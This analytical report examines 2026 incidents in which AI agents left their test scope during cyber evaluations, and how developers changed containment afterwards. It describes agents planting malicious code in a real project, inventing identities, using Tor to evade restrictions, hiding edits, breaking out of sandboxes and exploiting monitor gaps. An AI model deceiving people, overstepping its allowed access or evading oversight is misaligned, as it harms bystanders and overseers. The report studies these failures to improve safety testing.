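AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, however. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Sol's run was connected too, since Sol picked up an access token that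 another developer's agent had left in public view.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the task. It submitted a change containing malicious code. When the change drew suspicion, the agent created a second identity to vouch for the first. It also emailed the maintainers under invented names and hid instructions meant for AI coding tools. After someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

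A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. According to AISI's technical report, one member of the public who was suspicious of the malicious code ran it in an isolated environment to test it, and the agent briefly had access to that person's machine.

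Sol's actions were less dramatic. It registered accounts with outside network services and made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code meant for software in the range. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to attack the institute's own systems. So the virtual machines protected AISI as intended, but AISI had left open the network settings that were meant to protect everyone else.

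### How the test went wrong

In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, and the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted scope. Like the impossible tasks in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, this gave the agent a reason to search elsewhere. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts cannot fully explain them.

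The missing limits on internet use affected every run. AISI told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems they could not, but it did not say how they could use the rest of the internet. A human tester would probably have understood that being allowed to download a tool from GitHub does not mean being allowed to deceive the people who maintain projects there. AISI had assumed something similar about the models. It explains that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

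AISI relied on that assumption instead of a technical control, so nothing on the network would stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly. The assumption may have been sound for earlier models, which were less capable and perhaps less persistent. AISI has admitted that it did not revisit it "quickly enough", although it had several reasons to. Its own spring tests had shown models completing an entire network attack, Sol had run code on an external service in an earlier AISI test, and OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion four days before the new runs began.

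AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation, so it depended on its general security alerts. One went off on 28 July because the agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. If the agent had kept to ordinary connections, its traffic might have looked like that of an agent downloading tools, and the alert could have come much later or not at all. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found the malicious code change.

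At Irregular, a closed network would have been enough to prevent the attacks, and everyone thought the network was closed. AISI's position was more difficult because it wanted realistic attackers, who use the internet. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* quotes Irregular making the same case for controlled internet access, even after its own incidents. The argument supports giving agents some access, but it doesn't show that they need full access. An agent that has to install a scanning tool needs to reach a few download sites, but it doesn't need to open accounts or email strangers. AISI could have limited access in this way with the finer controls it already used elsewhere.

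### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had done what the exercise asked while holding a false belief that Anthropic had given them. They pursued no goals of their own and never deliberately tried to escape. If a company tells a professional tester that every machine in a building is part of the exercise, but one belongs to the neighbours, most people would blame the company for the first intrusion.

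The comparison to a professional weakens as the evidence accumulates. A professional who had to invent an identity and look for money to rent a phone number would probably stop and ask. Anthropic conceded in July that Mythos 5's conduct was "short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed.

OpenAI's account of the AISI test puts more weight on authorisation. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which AISI also considers a possible cause. OpenAI does not claim that this made Sol's actions acceptable, and it reports that AISI called them unsanctioned because they involved real outside services and were not needed to complete the task.

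Others thought the result reflected the testers' choices more than the models. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. With the classifiers disabled as well, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. That seems unlikely, since AISI's account is embarrassing for the institute and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

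Willison is right that the open network made the attacks possible, but it does not explain why almost all of them came from one model. All seven models had the same open connection, and AISI recorded no unsanctioned actions by five of them. The numbers are small, and the other models may have lacked the ability to get as far. But the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is harder to attribute to ability alone, because Sol is also a very strong hacking model.

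Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The term fits AISI's finding that the agents did all this to solve the range. The distinction between operational and alignment failure is partly artificial, because a model can pursue exactly the task it received and still be misaligned if it is willing to harm people unconnected to the task.

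By September, Anthropic had largely come to accept this view. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now identifies two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task.

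The main evidence comes from rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with the clues altered. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed. Unclear authorisation therefore explains a good part of that model's behaviour, and clearer instructions might have prevented some of the damage. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although it more often acknowledged that people might be harmed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

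Separate copies of Mythos 5 also looked at individual results from the run without the surrounding context, and were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly but tended not to while it was trying to win. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and reports only weak evidence that the stated beliefs were insincere.

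Mythos 5 took part in both Irregular's test and AISI's. In Irregular's test, Anthropic had told it in the prompt that it had no internet access, which was false. In AISI's test, it had open access for downloading tools and still attacked outsiders, so the false prompt can't account for its conduct in general. However, AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the whole situation was fictional.

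Independent reviewers may settle more of this. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff under an initial eight-week agreement, and AISI also intends to review its own incident with METR. METR was still investigating Anthropic's incidents in early October, according to Tom's Guide (*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

The September findings show that the failure was not purely operational, so Anthropic has to address its training as well as ask Irregular for a better network. They also make the operational failure look more serious, because Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. When testers can't tell in advance how a model will use an open connection, they have to assume it will misuse one when they decide on the network. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments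 had been isolated as intended, and nothing in AISI's test contradicts that.

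## What transcript reviews and experiments show about safeguards during testing

After the July incidents, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reviewed old runs and tested how models behaved when conditions such as the instructions or the monitor changed. Testers had switched off so many protections in July that it was hard to tell which ones would have mattered. The experiments partly resolve this, and help distinguish protections that testers can leave on from those that would distort the score.

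### How often models broke into real systems

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, or one in 23,501, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six were repeats of a single test and hit the same company, so there were three separate incidents, or one per 47,002 runs.

Anthropic selected runs in which internet access was possible but does not say how many had an open connection, so neither figure measures the risk of running a capable model on an open network. If the connection was open in 3,000 runs (a hypothetical number), the rate in those runs would have been one in 500. Someone deciding whether to check the network before each test needs the rate for open connections, since the overall rate could be low only because most of the networks were closed.

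The search missed the fourth incident because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly. Anthropic noticed that some were missing only in August, while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude examine the remaining 9.2 million more closely. This scan found the four incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. That is reassuring, but Anthropic designed the scan knowing what those four looked like, so an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find.

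### Tasks that nobody had solved

OpenAI reviewed millions of its past runs, mainly to find out why its agents had behaved as they did. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, since (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

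Time may explain part of this. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to join the message board. An agent stuck on an impossible task therefore had more chances to find the board than one that finished quickly. Testers would do better to confirm that each task has a working solution in the environment where the agent will attempt it than to remove every unsolved task, because a test that current models can complete in full cannot measure further progress.

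In August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research said the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. If that is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough, but explaining the scoring in the prompt might have helped.

Two of the four Claude incidents began when the target became unreachable. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it an address that another machine was using. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times. The unreleased research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. In a third incident, Opus 4.7 worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag before looking elsewhere.

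Anthropic tested whether a working way to end the task would have helped the research model. It replayed the run with an added instruction that if the environment had failed, the model could end the task without penalty by giving a valid reason. When the replay started at the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, the model took this option every time, within four turns. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of cases. Offering this option does little harm to the test, because a run whose target is gone cannot produce a useful score.

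But agents also leave the scope when the task is solvable, as some did in AISI's July test. On 23 October 2026, AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 pursued its attack on an open-source project in that test, with lessons for overseeing models. AISI's August incident report had already traced the plan to a series of false inferences. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a project's name matched a word from the range's fictional theme, which led the agent to a second developer whose email domain matched a record on the agent's own machine. The agent decided to plant malicious code in one developer's software and wait for an automatic update to carry it into the range. Neither developer was connected with the test. A statement in the prompt that nothing on the public internet belonged to the exercise would have contradicted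 the plan at its first step.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone either. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that AISI was surprised by how far the agent went and concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

### What the models had learned in training

In one of the training runs behind OpenAI's research model, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often as training went on. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent explored the machine, gained administrator powers and changed the time. It received a reward for doing so, which makes similar behaviour more likely later. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data between separate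 runs, rose sharply.

OpenAI plots the rise in probing for only part of one training run, and it searched with hindsight. The trend is therefore better evidence of how this model came to behave as it did than of how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

Anthropic has experimental evidence that training of this kind affects whether a model attacks outside systems. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack in which the only way to complete the task was to attack outside systems. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit faulty scoring attacked it in 38 per cent of runs.

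Training can also make a model more careful. Anthropic has exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, but it left them out of Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers that omission a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower scores mean less biased reasoning, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Only the developer can provide such training, but testers benefit from it without changing anything.

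### How far instructions go

Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's run from around the point where it found the real company. With nothing changed, the model acted against the company's site in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67 per cent), because Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced the figure to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read pages or data. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the figure to zero.

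Mythos 5 was more likely to stop when it had just been reminded of the task's scope. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 55 per cent when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40 per cent when three turns did. Mythos 5 published its package about 1,400 actions into the run, so a single sentence at the start might have had little effect by then. However, the replays began close to the harmful actions, and a clear statement at the start might have kept the model from choosing that plan at all. A harness could also repeat the reminder at every turn.

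OpenAI reports a much larger effect but describes it less fully. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its scope during ExploitGym tasks. In the alignment chapter of its technical report, OpenAI first writes that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt (the model's standing instructions). It later reports a fall to less than one per cent of the baseline with Codex's harness and system prompt, and calls the experiments preliminary. The two figures agree, so OpenAI may have run one experiment and misnamed the product in one place, or run two with similar results.

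OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show which change caused the reduction. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, while research models usually get a lighter, generic prompt. The reduction is also relative. To take an invented baseline, if agents compromised outside systems in 10 per cent of runs, a 100-fold reduction would still leave one run in 1,000, or 30 intrusions in 30,000 runs. OpenAI gives no ExploitGym scores alongside these figures, so an outsider can't tell whether the agents stayed in bounds and still solved the tasks or attempted less.

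Clear rules do not stop every violation. The Decoder describes a separate AISI study in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic faced hacking tasks with clear rules and a defined path to the solution. All five cheated in some runs, at rates from 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, and their methods included actions the rules explicitly prohibited.

### Simulating the July behaviour

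In September 2026, AISI reported a test that drew on earlier incidents to see whether OpenAI's models would attack open-source projects and deceive developers. AISI ran the test in a simulation, so no live system was at risk, and switched off the cyber classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they use, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

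These rates count only completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's inclination to attack and its ability to succeed. Astra may have tried more often than Sol, or it may have completed more of the attacks it began. The comparison is still more reliable than any that AISI's July runs could support. As The Hacker News points out, AISI's incident report does not establish that Mythos 5 and Sol ran under matching conditions.

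AISI also rewrote the instructions so that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often requested permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Testers could easily fix the problem with automated replies. If nobody is available to answer, the harness can refuse any request to go outside the scope, or pause the run until someone has read it.

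AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Anthropic had the same problem when it recreated a broken capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. Anthropic's automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably have produced lower rates.

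These results matter even though the models had correctly spotted a simulation, because Mythos 5 also concluded that it was in a simulation during Irregular's test, when it was on the real internet. Nobody can forecast Astra's behaviour on a live network from the 29.2 per cent figure, but a tester choosing a sandbox for Astra has good reason to assume that it may attempt such an attack.

### Which protections could stay on

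Anthropic checked how several of its monitors would have handled the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers from its released models would have blocked all three, but they were triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, by the instructions for the exercise. Given only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40 per cent of turns, including many before the model had reached the internet. Such a classifier would end a hacking test almost immediately if it were left on.

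Anthropic's new live monitors look for a model leaving its environment, so they can ignore the attacks that the exercise permits. They reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. Monitors built for other purposes did less well. The monitor in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, checks each action before the agent takes it. It would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. An offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident and flagged the other two. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model used to review risky commands in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. The companies tested all these monitors on incidents they already understood, and the monitors might do worse against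 a new kind of escape.

| Protection | Can it stay on during a capability test? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scope instructions | Yes; the assigned target remains open to attack | Their effect on Mythos 5 faded within a few turns, and Astra sometimes went beyond them |
| Solvable tasks and a working exit | Yes; both make a failed run easier to interpret | Some agents leave the scope even when the task is solvable |
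| Monitoring for activity outside the environment | Yes, if it ignores permitted attacks | Evidence comes from known incidents |
| Production harness and system prompt | Unclear; they may make the model attempt less | OpenAI gives no task scores with its figures |
| Classifiers that block hacking | No; they block the task itself | Without them, containment has to do more |

With scope instructions, testers can measure whether a model can break into a chosen target without letting it attack anyone else. One objection is that these instructions may make the test less realistic, because a criminal would not tell a stolen model to spare bystanders, but a criminal would still choose a target. To measure separately whether a model will go beyond its target on its own, testers can make the instructions less explicit inside a full simulation, as AISI did with Astra.

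### What isolation costs in realism

According to OpenAI, AISI allowed internet access in its July test partly to make the test realistic. If isolation lowers a model's score and the developer then releases the model with safeguards that are too weak, the release could put far more people at risk than a single test would.

Open access can also distort a test. According to The Hacker News, Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get its malicious code into the open-source project. This showed a good deal about the model's persistence and willingness to deceive people, but very little about whether it could break into AISI's range.

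Much of what makes a range unrealistic would remain even if agents could browse the web. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, imitates the hardened network of a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI attached many caveats to these results, including that the network had no human defenders, real users or cloud services for managing logins, and that a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than intended.

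The need for downloads may also be shrinking. The agents in Zero Energy started on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many hacking tools, and they built or repaired other tools themselves. Testers could load more tools and documentation in advance, although these would go out of date and an agent could not look up new research.

Isolation probably distorts measurements of what a model is inclined to do more than measurements of what it can do. A closed network has to imitate the outside world, and a model that notices the imitation may behave differently, as Astra may have done. Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name despite AISI's precautions.

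Testers could measure how much isolation lowers a model's success rate by running the same model on the same tasks with and without internet access and discarding any answers it had looked up. Neither of Anthropic's two reports on the incidents includes such a comparison. The ten attempts that AISI has typically made on a range would be far too few. A tester would need about 390 runs with access and 390 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price the 780 runs would cost about $130,000.

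A large developer could easily afford to run the same tests with and without internet access, but half the runs would put a capable model on the open internet with its classifiers off. A weaker model would be safer but might gain less from the internet. Testers could instead compare a closed network with one that reaches only a few download sites. This would show how much downloadable tools matter, but it wouldn't measure the value of the wider web.

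## When findings or incidents changed how models were contained

Several organisations tightened containment in the second half of 2026, including OpenAI, which stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Testers who respond to a capability result, rather than an accident, can act before anyone is harmed. Only one of the main cases followed a capability result, and OpenAI announced that result 18 days after learning that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

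| Trigger | What stopped | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | OpenAI, 7 August: work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Largest training run restarted on 28 August; some smaller runs still on hold on 1 September |
| Harm to outsiders | OpenAI, July: research runs that could execute code or use the internet; two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | Ended; work resumed in rebuilt environments |
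| Harm to outsiders | Anthropic, 23 July: all cyber evaluations | External tests resumed by the end of August, without internet access by default |
| Harm to outsiders | AISI, 28 July: highest-risk cyber evaluations | Most testing able to resume by 1 October |
| Observed behaviour | OpenAI, disclosed 20 July: internal use of a model built for long tasks | Restored, with monitoring |
| Observed behaviour | OpenAI, after 20 September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Ended after 11 days |

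### Astra and the Critical designation

The capability finding concerned Astra, which OpenAI was still developing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, based on expert assessments and on evaluations from the previous few days. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet a stricter set of security requirements. A test result had therefore changed the conditions for further testing within days, while the release was still weeks away.

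On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the designation, and some of the evidence was directly relevant to sandboxes. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI then gave it 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on them. Test environments rely on similar barriers, so engineers could conclude that even a well-maintained sandbox might not hold Astra on its own. They can learn much less about which barrier to distrust from the share of capture-the-flag tasks that a model solves.

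OpenAI required testing and training to take place in isolated environments with restricted network and tool access and sandboxed execution. It also strengthened protection of the model's weights. It required monitoring whenever Astra was used with tools, but only during reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at Sol's level.

The controls on release were different. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests. In tests that tried to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The company also set stricter limits for riskier accounts and initially gave only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber functions. It monitored for unauthorised actions during both testing and release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may ask customers to review a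 flagged action, while a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

Astra is the best evidence that a capability result can determine containment, but the timing makes it hard to tell how much of the change was due to the result alone. OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems because of the Hugging Face intrusion, and it attributes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which included some of Astra's training, to the same intrusion. In February, with no recent accident, the first High rating had led to safeguards mainly for customers, though OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also calls for more safeguards during development at the Critical level. Most likely, the intrusion led OpenAI to build much stricter environments, and the Astra result then helped decide which work had to move into them first.

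The controls also depended on the type of test, and the strictest ones applied to cyber work even when it did not involve Astra. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to the new environments. As of 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet moved.

OpenAI also measured whether Astra was inclined to leave its scope, by placing tempting targets in the security infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks produced the opposite ranking. Both results may be right, since the tests used different targets and instructions. But a developer that had relaxed Astra's sandbox because of the first result would have been unprepared for the behaviour in the second. This is a good reason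 to base containment mainly on what a model can do.

### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI's emergency measures in July cut much of its research off from the network. The company paused every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then examined each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. This restart was far more cautious than the one on 7 July, when cyber tests resumed the day after engineers rebuilt a single service.

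The new network design is meant to survive the failure of any single barrier. Suppose an agent has to get through two barriers and each fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one run out of 10,000, but if the same stolen password opens both, the second barrier adds no protection. OpenAI also made changes that reduce the risk of such shared failures. It removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active even when nobody needs them. It also required stronger isolation for software that processes a model's output, because a model could attack a program through the text it sends.

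By November, the design had three nested parts: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and an outer perimeter that cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access.

That rule does not depend on a capability score. In August, OpenAI reserved its strictest controls for Astra and cyber work, but by November it was applying one network rule to all frontier training. With a uniform rule, testers don't have to choose an environment before they know what a model can do. It is also more burdensome, since a model that turns out to be harmless gets the same treatment as Astra.

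OpenAI also changed its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and send anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of concern. If a breach of a critical boundary is likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the 30-minute rule for pausing the activity then applies.

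Under this rule, the 27 June run would probably have stopped, because responders could not have ruled out a breach. Including the research team also means the people running the test hear about the alert. But an agent could still have an hour to act, and the rule relies on tired people pausing their own work at night.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. At that rate, monitoring would add about $34 to one of AISI's $168 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a small amount for a single test, but monitoring a developer's entire training programme is expensive, which may be why OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

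Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They assessed what was in place by 21 July, before most of the expansion. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact for sensitive information.

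OpenAI also had less control over tests that other organisations ran on its models. In August, it promised to give those testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. CyberScoop reported that, after the incidents at Irregular and AISI, OpenAI said publicly that it would review its procedures for outside tests, including how it assesses requests for internet access and sets conditions for stopping a run. If OpenAI follows through, a contractor will no longer be able to open network access without OpenAI knowing.

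### Restarts at Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access in old transcripts. In early August, The Indian Express reported that the affected evaluations were still on hold while Anthropic added safeguards. External tests resumed by the end of August, after a pause of roughly five weeks, under the new rule against internet access by default.

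No capability result prompted this default, which applies to less capable models as well as to Mythos 5. As with OpenAI's rule for training, Anthropic can close the network without first predicting what a model can do. Capability would still matter when a tester asked for an exception, because the same connection may be much more dangerous with a more capable model.

On 28 July, soon after receiving an alert, AISI stopped all related evaluations, disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models and isolated the machines involved. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed that, before resuming them, it would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations live, and reconsider the design of both the tests and their environments.

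On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the work, which AISI described as a first phase, with more security work to follow. AISI had also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. That may be the most useful change, because the open network had been a deliberate decision that nobody reconsidered in time.

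Security testing alone might not have exposed that decision, because the agents in AISI's July test did not need to escape. In March, AISI had introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. On 7 July, it published an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search the institute's own research platform for misconfigurations. Both were sensible precautions, and AISI was ahead of many testers in taking them.

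AISI continued to study dangerous behaviour during the pause. It published its simulated test of Astra, which put no live system at risk, on 28 September, before the general restart.

By December, AISI was running demanding hacking tests again, including those on the Zero Energy range. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, so live monitoring now has to continue through nights and staff changes. An outside security company helped prepare the range, but a misconfigured router still let agents skip the first stage of the attack, which shows that capable agents find such mistakes even after careful preparation.

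Zero Energy also shows a drawback of building a range from virtual machines. AISI had to turn off a Windows security feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Turning it off may have made the attack easier.

AISI's testing also depends on access to the models. In October, the UK's AI minister said the institute was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. In September, AISI had written that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

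### Pauses that followed a model's behaviour

A developer can also tighten containment because a model has misbehaved, before it harms anyone outside the company. On 20 July, the same day it realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had tightened containment of the internal model known for disproving a mathematical conjecture. The company cut off staff access until it had built monitoring for the model's long sessions.

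This was a good response, but OpenAI had not extended such monitoring to the ExploitGym evaluations, where the agents were also persistent and had fewer safeguards.

OpenAI's other pause of this kind came after the containment it had just rebuilt failed. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, gained limited internet access, and reached a public chatbot. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

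Detection had improved much more than isolation since July, when OpenAI took well over a week to discover that its agents were on the internet. In August, OpenAI had written that it was only starting to implement its new requirements, so the September breach may have occurred in a part of the network that was not finished. Engineers may instead have planned for a compromised service and overlooked a wrongly configured one.

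OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. In November, it disclosed that the pause had lasted 11 days, so it ended around 1 October if it began on the day of the breach, or a few days later if it did not. The company also described a system called Control Room, which can stop further output from a model in a research workload within 35 seconds of being instructed to. Control Room works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so staff do not have to rely on each research project having its own shutdown method.

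Such a switch would have helped on 19 July, when it took five and a half hours after the alert to stop any runs. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the instruction. If OpenAI's staff used all the time the August rule allows, the alert and the decision would take an hour, and the shutdown would take about one per cent of the total time.

TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, so the September breach may not have been the only reason for it. In December, OpenAI presented the pause as a competitive sacrifice made without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but says it decided this independently of any security incident, so the delay is weak evidence that findings or accidents change containment.

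### Simulated websites in place of the internet

Testers who cut off an agent's internet access need another way to see how it behaves online. Google's Chrome security team has built a simulated web, called Mirror Dimension, for agents that browse on a user's behalf. According to Mediasat's report on the team's account, it has thousands of simulated sites, including shops and social media feeds. Google built it because real websites keep changing and an agent with unrestricted access to them can do real harm. The engineers do not cite any particular capability result or accident as a reason for building it.

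When the agent requests an ordinary web address, such as www.youtube.com, a browser inside an isolated sandbox tries to load the page. The sandbox intercepts the connection and passes it to a local server, which returns an imitation of the page. Chrome would normally refuse to load it, because an attacker would intercept a connection in the same way. The local server therefore creates a security certificate for each request, which the sandboxed browser accepts because Google has configured it to trust the issuer.

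The imitations have to be convincing, since agents often recognise a static or unfinished page as a test. One AI agent writes the specification for a site, another builds it, and others check that it works. For example, a simulated shop keeps items in the basket and accepts discount codes. Each run starts from the same clean state, which also stops agents from leaving messages or accounts for later runs, as agents did at OpenAI and AISI.

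Google mainly uses the system to test defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to mislead an agent. At first, engineers selected each attack by adding a term to the page's address, but models identified the test from that term. The engineers then moved the signal to a part of the request outside the address. The system now generates more than 1,000 variants of an attack per engineer each day, compared with the few dozen an engineer can produce by hand.

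This design would be harder to use for a hacking test, because a browsing agent mostly looks at pages, while a hacking agent also examines the infrastructure behind them. If one issuer has signed the certificates for every site, a capable agent could easily notice. Even genuine certificates had helped convince Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation, so an artificial issuer would probably make it more suspicious.

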